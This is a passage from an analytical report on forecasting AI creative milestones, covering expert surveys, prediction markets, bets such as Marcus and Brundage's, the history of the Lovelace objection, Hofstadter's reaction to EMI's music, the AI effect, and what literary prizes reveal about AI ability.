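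He also tested the idea by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should have stayed the same if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and moved six years later if they always picked the same comfortable distance. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. The forecast for a Top 40 song was typical, moving from 2026 to 2029. The bestseller was one of three big exceptions, along with the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, and came 14 years closer.

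### Predicting things that had already happened

The 2022 survey kept the old list of milestones, including some that AI had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but respondents in 2022 expected AI to be able to win the World Series in 2027. Alexander judged that by 2021 AI had also learned to write simple sorting programs and to group unfamiliar images, both of which respondents expected in 2025.

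Some of the survey's errors may come from questions that looked like tricks, since a researcher who sees poker on a list of future achievements may assume that the question means something harder. Alexander rightly points out that this can't explain the errors on five milestones that nobody had reached when the survey closed. His judges decided that ChatGPT, which came out about three months later, satisfied all five. The respondents had predicted that they would take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

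He counts nine milestones as reached by early 2023. All nine came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and the respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved correlated only weakly with the actual order, at between 0.1 and 0.2.

Alexander contrasts this with the 2016 respondents, whom he considers remarkably accurate. They expected AI to win at poker in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did both on time. But these dates are again the median answers of the people who were asked for years. Averaging the probabilities from the same survey gives 2020 for poker and 2026 for the essay, and using the median parameters gives 2021 and 2025. Those forecasts are still decent, but much less impressive than getting both years exactly right.

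It can be hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached, even in video games. The Atari milestone requires a program to outperform professional game testers on every Atari game. Zhang and colleagues count it as achieved in March 2020 by DeepMind's Agent57, but Alexander's table, made three years later, lists it as not yet achieved. Researchers who disagree about Atari are unlikely to agree on whether a program has written a bestseller.

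The 2022 dates for creative work deserve little weight, and if they have the same bias as the others, they are probably too late. The 2023 figures are better because about 250 people answered each question, ten times as many as in 2016, and they had used ChatGPT for most of a year. AI Impacts says the predicted time until AI writes a bestseller fell by more than half between the two surveys. That implies the average date across all respondents in the 2022 survey was about 2035 or later, so Alexander's 2032 again looks early because it covers only one group.

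### Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting sites score predictions and let people revise them at any time. Two questions on Metaculus concern almost the same event. *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020) is a yes-or-no question about the bestseller list before 2030, and *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) is about the date.

On 18 October 2025, the yes-or-no question stood at 52%, with 270 forecasters. On 23 October, the date question had a median of 25 October 2029, with 99 forecasters and a likely range from March 2027 to March 2035. The two forecasts agree closely, because that median implies a 50% chance by 25 October 2029 and about 51% or 52% by the end of that year. The forecasters, many of whom may have answered both questions, therefore seem to have treated "written by a language model" and "AI-generated" as the same thing.

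A third question is whether at least a quarter of the No. 1 fiction bestsellers will be "primarily written by AI" by 2050. The forecast was 32% on 18 October 2025 and 25% on 23 October. There were 132 forecasters on both days, so the change presumably came from people revising their forecasts. Seven points in five days is a large change for a question about 2050, which suggests that the exact figure doesn't mean much.

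All these numbers are more than a year old and predate both "Rubberz" charting and Hachette's cancellation of *Shy Girl*. The cancellation may have changed how forecasters expect publishers to treat such books.

The Metaculus headlines don't say whether the publisher has to admit that a machine wrote the book. Markets on Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, differ on this point. Some require that AI be the credited author and others don't. For the same deadline, the market that requires credit should always have the lower probability, because any book that satisfies it would satisfy the other as well. How much lower depends on how often such books will carry a credit:

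P(credited AI bestseller) = P(AI bestseller) × P(credited, given that it is one)

If the chance of an AI bestseller is 52% and one in five would credit the machine, the chance of a bestseller that credits the machine is about 10%. One in five may be too high, given that no book in the Amazon study that opened this report carried a statement about AI use. If a market doesn't require the credit, and a machine-written novel reaches the list without anyone finding out, the market will resolve as if no such book had made it. Its price therefore depends on both the chance that such a book reaches the list and the chance that people find out.

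Forecasting sites have a track record to check. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only how often something has happened before. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) next time. Something that has not happened in any of the last ten years gets 1/12, or about 8%, for next year. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 on AI questions. Alexander describes the AI improvement as about half as big, but 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. The forecasts about AI were worse than the others, though not by as much as he suggests, and 56 questions is a small sample.

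None of this shows how well Metaculus does on creative milestones, since most of these questions concern ordinary events such as product releases.

### A milestone that mathematicians can check

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when an AI could do a task that doesn't depend on taste: pick a famous open problem from a list, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and solve it with no further human input. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The respondents gave even odds of this happening within 27 years, or by about 2050. They expected an AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years sooner.

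A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Researchers had expected a proof to take until the middle of the century, but it came three years after they were asked. It is still unclear whether the supposedly easier event has happened.

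If we treat the survey's 50% chance over 27 years as a constant chance per year, it comes to about 2.5% a year, or 7% for the first three years. Events with a 7% chance do happen, but this one adds to the evidence that these respondents' dates run late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. Over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year. This seems far more optimistic than the survey, partly because the questions differ. LEAP counts a solution by a mathematician who gets substantial help from AI, while the survey requires the machine to work alone once it has the list. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly fits LEAP's wording, but whether it fits the survey's depends on how much the people involved contributed.

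Credit is therefore arguable in mathematics too, but mathematicians can confirm the achievement without settling who deserves it, because they can check a proof line by line without knowing who or what wrote it. Companies also have a reason to disclose AI's role. A company whose AI helps to prove a famous theorem will want everyone to know, whereas an author who uses AI to help write a thriller will probably keep quiet about it.

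Even here, a question about recognition would have a different answer from one about the mathematics. The Clay Institute considers awarding a Millennium Prize only after a solution has been published and at least two more years have passed. Although the mathematics is done, a forecast that "AI wins a Millennium Prize" could not be proved right before late 2028.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

Two people making a bet have to agree on its terms, which are often better than those of a survey question because each side expects the other to look for loopholes.

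In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to arrange objects as a prompt described. At the time they often mixed up the details of prompts with several objects, for example by putting a hat on the wrong character. Alexander thought larger models would fix this, but Vitor doubted it. They agreed on five prompts, one of which was for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025 they would have the best available model make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

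These terms were easier to meet than they look. Suppose a model gets each prompt right only one time in ten. It has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, which would have won the bet.

In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, based on results from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. He counted three of the five as correct. Many readers disagreed, and so did workers at a data-labelling company whose head had them examine the pictures. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In July 2025 he announced again that he had won, this time with pictures from ChatGPT, and Branwen agreed.

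The bet had fixed prompts, a fixed number of tries, a deadline and a named judge. People still argued about whether a picture matched its prompt, but this was a narrow question that didn't require anyone to decide whether the pictures were good, and the argument ended.

### Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a much broader bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. Brundage gave odds of 10 to 1. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

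The two men defined some tasks much more precisely than others. One task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can verify. They tightened this until the AI had to succeed on 20 papers out of 20, which makes the outcome clear but is very demanding. A system that handles 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that handles 99% would pass 82% of the time.

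Another task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books with little or no human involvement, but that phrase is not defined. The task avoids one difficulty with prizes, because nobody has to give the AI an award or even let it enter. But the judges have to imagine what the Pulitzer board would think of a book it will never consider. Even the board can find it hard to decide which books deserve the prize. In 2012 its jurors nominated three novels, and the board awarded no fiction prize.

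This matters more than one task in ten normally would, because the list also includes screenplays of Oscar calibre and scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, so three tasks are defined by the standard of a prize. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. Even if AI does everything else on the list, he can't win unless the judges accept at least one of these three, so $20,000 may depend on what they take "caliber" to mean. The bet has about a year left.

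## Why creativity milestones kept shifting

Marcus and Brundage may well disagree at the end of 2027 about whether a machine's book is of Pulitzer calibre. People were arguing over similar questions before anyone had built a computer. When a machine reached a milestone that people had proposed, someone usually argued that it didn't count, sometimes with good reason.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

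In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In her commentary on the article, *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. This became the standard objection to machine creativity and is the idea behind the Lovelace Test.

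In a less well-known passage of the notes, Lovelace suggests that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length if someone could express the relations between musical pitches in a form it could work on. So she didn't think that composing music amounted to originating anything, and a machine that wrote good string quartets wouldn't have refuted her. In another, she says that the engine could follow mathematical analysis but had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", a claim that is much easier to check. She also warned that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them.

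Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about and had no evidence that a machine could do more. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too, given the right program.

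Turing then considered two variants of the objection. The first was that machines never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. The second was that machines never take us by surprise. He replied that they surprised him all the time, because he hadn't worked out in advance what they would do. A critic might say that the surprise is a creative act by the person who feels it, but Turing answered that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us.

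The argument from surprise is weaker than it looks, since random statements surprise people too. Turing's better idea was to build a simple "child" machine and educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. Developers now train language models in a broadly similar way, and no developer could write out the instructions for writing a good poem. These systems therefore poorly fit Lovelace's description of a machine that does what we know how to order it to do.

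Turing also predicted that describing how a machine could do something wouldn't much impress critics who say it never will. Any such method has to be mechanical, he thought, so it will seem "really rather base" to them.

### Simon's ten years

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a speech Herbert Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the four forecasts in it. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". By then, computers would also have discovered and proved an important new mathematical theorem and written music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

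The forecast about music was less bold than it sounds. In the same speech, Simon mentioned that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the result was "aesthetically interesting". According to BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts*, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had programmed it to generate notes more or less at random, with the odds for each note depending on what came before. The program then kept only the notes that obeyed rules of classical harmony and counterpoint. Ventura's imaginary RASTER also generates at random and then filters, but the ILLIAC program's filter was good enough to produce a string quartet.

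One judge had already found the music interesting, and Simon needed only several critics to find it valuable. But he didn't say how many critics, whether they would know that a computer had written the piece, or whose music they should compare it with. So when the ten years ran out in 1967, someone determined to defend the forecast could have found a few friendly reviewers.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offers aspiring prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), he charged that their forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Those charges leave open what people should conclude if one of the forecasts came true.

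The chess forecast came closest to being settled in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue did not become champion, because only people can hold the title, but Simon's forecast had made an exception for rules that kept a computer from competing.

### Hofstadter on chess

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ended *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds, mathematics and music, with some guesses about AI. One was that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. According to UC Santa Cruz (1996), he speculated in the early 1980s that a machine that became chess champion, or composed deep and original music, might even have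 to be conscious.

Ernest Davis, who later took a dim view of ChatGPT's verse, reread the book between Kasparov's win in his first match against Deep Blue and his loss in the second. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis says that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's chess forecast, since a program built on the narrowest possible principles could already beat almost anyone. Deep Blue couldn't explain what checkmate was, or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, and Deep Blue could not step back from anything. Davis added that this would still matter if a later program beat Kasparov.

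Hofstadter eventually came to a similar view. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because we learn nothing from its success about how people play.

### Hofstadter on music

He was much less calm about music. In the book he had written that a program would write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. He called the idea that a cheap music box might soon turn out pieces Chopin or Bach could have written "a grotesque and shameful misestimation" of the human spirit. He did allow for "forgeries", shallow imitations of existing music, according to extracts on Unearned Wisdom, a book-summary site.

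David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had begun work in 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). EMI chops up a composer's works and reassembles the pieces into something new. Two constraints stop the result from being a jumble. Each voice has to flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to go in the sort of place it occupied there. Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

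In 1995 Douglas Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin written by the composing program EMI, and played it through several times at his piano. He found a few glitches, but the piece seemed to him to express something, and he was "truly shaken". He says that if he had read only a description of how EMI worked, he would have paid it little or no attention, which is very close to what Turing predicted.

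He then lectured on EMI around North America and had audiences vote on short unlabelled pieces by Bach and by the program. Usually about two thirds picked out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook each for the other. These teachers were probably the nearest thing to Simon's critics that anyone had tested. But the test used only one piece by each, so an untypical Chopin mazurka may have misled them.

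The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. *Silicon Bach*, a reposted report by George Johnson of *The New York Times*, describes a pianist, Winifred Kerner, playing three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one was by EMI, and one was by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and attributed Larson's to the computer, which disappointed him. The test again used one piece per composer, and Kerner presumably knew which was her husband's, which could have affected her playing. EMI also could have fooled this audience without being as good as Bach.

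That autumn, Hofstadter also organised a series of symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. The symposium on EMI, covered in Stanford Channel's *Musical Composition Part 4*, included a two-hour concert where the audience voted on unlabelled pieces.

Hofstadter thought that denying the power of EMI's music would be "cowardly and dishonest". Rather than say it didn't count, he considered lowering his opinion of people. His three reasons for pessimism were that Chopin, music in general or the human mind might be a lot shallower than he had thought.

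### The AI effect

The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. Its best-known formulation, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, is attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contains his chess forecast.

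People can mean three different things when they say that AI milestones keep shifting. One is that the field changes what it counts as AI. Researchers once regarded reading printed text as a central problem in AI and now treat it as ordinary engineering, which could happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. A stronger claim is that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine seems to have it. A third is that they redefine what it is to be human.

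The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested the third in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 people. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctive to people, such as personality, a sense of humour, moral views and relationships. Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) describes the checks and the main experiment. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, by a little on the shared ones and by a lot on the distinctive ones. The researchers then had about 800 other people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rate how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human.

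People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further studies tested whether participants were just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, and whether any article that made something non-human seem human would have the same effect. In the last study, merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

The shift may be small. An experiment with about 400 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. A small shift may still matter if news about AI has pushed people in the same direction every week since the experiment, as Monin suspects. The experiment took place before ChatGPT came out.

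Santoro and Monin had expected readers to downgrade the shared attributes too, but readers didn't. People who had just read that machines are good at logic did not rate logic as any less essential to being human. This goes against the usual account of the AI effect, in which an ability loses its status once a machine has it. Creativity was not among the twenty attributes, so the experiments didn't directly test whether people move it from one list to the other.

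*AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind, with a correlation of 0.71 among Westerners and 0.36 among Easterners. This fits the idea of AI as a rival group, but the study is correlational, and mere exposure to AI was associated with weaker identification once the researchers controlled for experience and other factors.

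Contact with a machine can also lower people's view of one another. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which watching an emotional, dancing robot made participants see people as less human if the robot's other abilities were roughly human. The effect reversed when those abilities were superhuman. Hofstadter's worry about Chopin looks like the first reaction, since a program that wrote mazurkas about as well as a person made the person seem more like a program.

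### Four explanations

A milestone's date can change without its meaning changing. When the date for a Top 40 song slipped in Alexander's tables, the wording of the survey question had stayed the same, so only respondents' expectations had changed. The explanations below are about changes in meaning.

People may shift the milestones to protect their belief that humans are distinctive. Santoro noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories over the best players of the board game Go, they often turned to what AI couldn't do yet. The label penalty in *Defending humankind* also supports this explanation, because it depended on people's belief that creativity is uniquely human. But the explanation doesn't fit Hofstadter, who had as much to protect as anyone and refused to deny what he had heard. An objection can also be correct whatever its motive, as when someone says out of wounded pride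 that Deep Blue doesn't understand chess.

The milestone may have been a stand-in for something else, which is by far the best explanation for chess. Hofstadter thought a machine would need general intelligence to beat everyone, so he cared about a win as proof of that intelligence, not for the title itself. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which showed that there was another way. After that, it would have been a mistake to keep treating a win at chess as evidence of general intelligence.

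Music is harder to explain this way because people want beautiful music for its own sake. Someone can shrug at a good chess program without losing anything, but it is odd to be moved by a mazurka and then dismiss it. The best explanation is that music was also a stand-in, for contact with another person. Hofstadter had always taken pieces of music to be "direct soul-to-soul messages", and many people seem to agree with him to some extent. In one of the experiments covered by PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, researchers showed museum visitors AI-generated paintings of miners, garment workers and disaster survivors. They told half the visitors that a man or woman named Jamie Kendricks had painted them and the other half that an AI program had. The AI label reduced the empathy people felt. If listeners want a message from someone, only music written by a person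 can satisfy them, and a forecast about the quality of AI music won't address what they care about.

A feat may lose its worth once it is common. Hofstadter imagined computers producing masterpieces in huge numbers, and it's hard to believe that anyone would treasure the ten-thousandth. The same is true of people's work. Larson could write a convincing two-part invention in the style of Bach, but nobody ranks him with Bach for it, because Bach had already invented the style. So some of the coolness towards EMI has nothing to do with its being a machine. EMI also didn't disprove one of Hofstadter's 1979 forecasts, that computers would not find new kinds of beauty for a long time. But loss of novelty would make enthusiasm fade gradually as copies pile up. It can't explain why people dismissed Deep Blue at once, even though Deep Blue was the first chess program to beat a reigning world champion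 in a match at tournament speed.

Finally, milestones may shift because the institutions that measure success change their rules. Rule changes explain very little of what happened with chess or Bach, but a good deal of what happened in 2026, when the record industry's new principles and ARIA's code made some AI recordings ineligible for the charts. A song can become ineligible even if listeners' opinions of it stay the same. Simon allowed for rule changes in his 1957 chess forecast but not in his music forecast, perhaps because critics have no formal rules.

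### Was the objection on record first?

Revising a milestone is legitimate when the result has taught us something, such as that search can win at chess, but evasive when people change the definition only to keep the same answer. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because we can't see people's motives. A simple test is whether the critic wrote the objection down before learning the result, which we can often check from the dates.

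Anders Sandberg passes the test. In *Music*, a mailing-list post, Sullivan (1997) recalls recently reminding the list of Simon's forecast about music. Sandberg replied that EMI was probably best described as "computer assisted composition", but could well fool some people in a musical Turing test. He gave this reason for withholding full credit from the machine, while expecting it to succeed, a few days before *The New York Times* reported on the contest in Oregon. The table applies the test to some other cases.

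| Result | Objection | When the critic wrote it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | The program can't abstract (Davis) | Before that match | Yes |
| The same | Its success says nothing about how people play (Hofstadter, in Longreads) | After he had forecast in 1979 that only general intelligence could win | No |
| EMI's music fools experts, 1990s | Such pieces are "forgeries" (Hofstadter's book, as extracted by Unearned Wisdom) | 1979, before EMI existed | Yes, though he didn't rely on it |
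| AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | People may have helped too much | 2023, in the wording of Grace and colleagues' survey | Yes |
| Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" charts in Australia, 2026 | The recording isn't substantially human made (ARIA) | After it had charted | No |

Requiring critics to state their objections in advance is too strict, because Hofstadter fails that test on chess even though his later view is correct. Few people in 1979 knew how far search would go, so he could hardly have written the objection down then. A late objection is worth considering if the critic admits that the old forecast failed, as Davis did on Hofstadter's behalf, and names a new criterion that some machine could meet. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate would qualify as such a criterion. Current language models can answer them, so anyone who adopted them in 1996 as the real test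 of understanding chess should now say that machines have passed it.

Writing about the history of automated composition, Ames complains that many critics judged the music by ad hoc criteria that had nothing to do with what its makers were attempting, and that people took the limits of one or two methods as proof that computers could never compose.

Enthusiasts can also shift milestones by relaxing them after the fact. When Alexander first claimed to have won his bet, he counted robots as people, which nobody had agreed to in advance.

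Making an objection early is no use if it is so broad that nothing could ever count against it. Boden notes that many people, including otherwise hard-headed scientists, deny that a computer could ever be creative. Their view is consistent, and they will never have to move a milestone because they have never accepted one. People often use Lovelace's remark about originating things as this kind of blanket objection.

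Lovelace's remark about anticipating analytical truths is different, because a machine could prove it wrong, at least as a claim about computers in general. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the obvious candidate. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, so the proof must contain steps that they had not found. Someone could still defend Lovelace by saying that Riemann did the anticipating in 1859 and the machine only confirmed his guess. Simon's forecast lends this some support, since he said that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem. But the same argument would apply to Andrew Wiles, who became famous in the 1990s for proving a theorem that Fermat had stated more than three centuries earlier, and hardly anyone thinks that this made his proof uncreative.

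## What a prize or chart place tells a forecaster about ability

AI's ability to help find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is beyond dispute, but no one has yet received the million-dollar prize for that proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the computer-checked proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also said that it would not hurry its evaluation, because its rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness, and mathematicians have to understand the proof before they can accept it.

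It is hard to tell whether a system could write a prize-winning novel, so forecasters are tempted to take the lack of a prize as a sign that it can't. How strong a sign it is depends on what else has to happen before a machine-written book wins.

### Five conditions

Five things must be true before a literary prize goes openly to a novel written by AI. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

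| Condition | Chance, if everything above it holds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A system can write a book good enough to win | 0.9 | 90% |
| Someone makes such a book and enters it | 0.8 | 72% |
| They disclose that AI wrote it | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| The rules allow it to compete | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| The jury chooses it | 0.05 | 0.54% |

The chance of a prize is about 0.5%. If the forecaster becomes less confident in the technology and lowers the first number from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance only falls to 0.3%. Doubling the jury's 0.05 raises it to 1.1%. The forecast is mostly about authors' candour, the rules and the jurors' tastes.

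The table also leaves out authors who don't disclose their use of AI. If their books pass as human work, and the jury likes them as much as the others, the chance that one wins is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 2.5%. On these numbers, an undisclosed AI winner is nearly five times as likely as a disclosed one.

Multiplying stages like this can mislead. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article, relays the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a forecaster who is reluctant to assign high probabilities can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six obstacles to Donald Trump's nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. That implied a 1.6% chance of the nomination, which Trump won. In his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method because it makes people think through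 the steps. When he used it to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, he chose in advance what probability would persuade him, to keep himself from adding stages until he got the answer he wanted.

Anyone could lower the 0.5% by splitting "enters it" into writing the book, finding a publisher and persuading the publisher to submit it. So the figure isn't much use as a forecast, but its implication about ability holds even if the figure is badly wrong.

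### A year without a prize

If the system can write the book, the other four numbers multiply to 0.6%, so the chance of no prize is still 99.4%. If it can't, and we ignore for now the other ways of winning, the chance of no prize is 100%. These chances are so close that a year without a prize is almost no evidence about ability. A forecaster who was 90% sure the system could write the book should be 89.95% sure after such a year, and it would take about 115 such years to halve the odds that it can. Even if the chance of a prize were 6% instead of 0.6%, one year without a prize would only lower the forecaster's confidence from 90% to 89.4%.

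The same is true of people. M. John Harrison, a veteran of British science fiction, became the oldest winner of the Booker Prize in November 2026. *M. John Harrison becomes oldest Booker winner for AI-tinged apocalyptic novel* (Heuclin and Kapoor, 2026) reports that it was his first time on the shortlist and that critics thought it long overdue. Anyone who had judged his ability by Booker shortlists would have underrated him for a long time.

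The lack of a prize for AI is stronger evidence about ability when AI work was almost certainly entered and allowed to compete. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, for science-minded short fiction, has long been open to AI. Its rules accept non-human entrants if the organisers can contact a guardian or agent, and Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) gives the latest results. The organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, up from 93 the year before. If those entries were exactly as good as the rest, all four winners in the general division would still be free of AI about 35% of the time. A year with that result would be only modest evidence against AI, but as strong as about 176 years without an AI winner at the imaginary prize above.

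Three of the four winners had used AI. Chance alone would produce three or more about 4% of the time. But people who use AI may also be keener entrants, and the 2,107 entries include some from children, who may use it less. Entrants counted as having used AI may also have used it very little.

### Winning without the ability

The winner of the top Hoshi prize disclosed using AI, but apparently only to invent the name of a fictional disease, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of AI-assisted prizewinners. Another of the three winners started from ChatGPT's material but fixed its broken logic and changed the ending. In 2022 Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks and won a lesser Hoshi award with one of them. Ashizawa had written most of that story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

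Rie Qudan also lowered her estimate of how much AI-generated text is in her Akutagawa Prize-winning novel. She first said 5%, but Yu gives her later figure as about one page out of 143, or 0.7%.

Some prizes are easy to win. In 2023 Shen Yang, writing as "QuartZen", won second prize in a Chinese science fiction competition with a story that AI generated over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited the entry and hid the experiment from the judges. But 18 stories shared second prize, and 90 of the roughly 200 entries won a prize.

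In 2021, a poetry collection credited to "Liza Gennart" won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original Slovak poetry book. Two people had trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. Readers could tell GPT-2's poems from human work unless a person had selected which ones they saw, so the prize doesn't show that the model could write a prize-winning book on its own.

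Choosing which poem to enter can raise a model's expected score. Suppose a jury would score a model's poems 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and it takes 67 to win. The model writes a hundred poems and someone picks one to enter. The best of the hundred would score about 75 on average, or 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the picker can reliably find it only if they share the jury's taste. If their scores correlate with the jury's at r, the chosen poem averages about 50 + 25r.

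| Who picks the poem | r | Average score | Chance of reaching 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a random draw) | 0 | 50 | 4.5% |
| A poor judge | 0.23 | 56 | about 13% |
| A good judge | 0.7 | 68 | about 53% |
| A perfect judge | 1 | 75 | 99% |

In Tutone and colleagues' study, the model judge's agreement with people about the creativity of human stories was 0.23. With a good judge, the same model becomes more than ten times as likely to reach the winning score, entirely because of better judging.

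In the market, authors can also make up for a lower chance of success per book by releasing more books. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' Amazon sample, books with substantial AI text made up 20% of all titles but only 10% of the 773 with the best early sales. A book with substantial AI text therefore had about a 2.7% chance of reaching the top group, against 6.2% for a book with no AI text. But some authors release dozens of AI books a year. If each book's chances were independent, an author with thirty AI books would have a 56% chance of getting at least one into the top group, while an author with three human-written books would have an 18% chance. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

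The lower sales of AI books don't show that machines write worse, either. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that most of the difference comes from which authors choose to use AI. An artist's existing following also matters, and the rapper behind "Rubberz" already had one.

The clearest success for a machine may be a web novel about an office worker with a talent for tidying up. It won both the grand prize and the readers' award in a 2025 fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that generative AI had made most of it, but it is unclear how many drafts the author discarded.

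### How much a win is worth

A win is better evidence than the lack of one, but a forecaster should also ask how likely it is to happen. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, score forecasting questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average:

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

Here p is the probability the forecaster now assigns to a claim, such as that a system has some ability, and q is the probability that the event happens. The forecaster's probability for the claim will become p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when x is 1/2 and 0 when x is 0 or 1.

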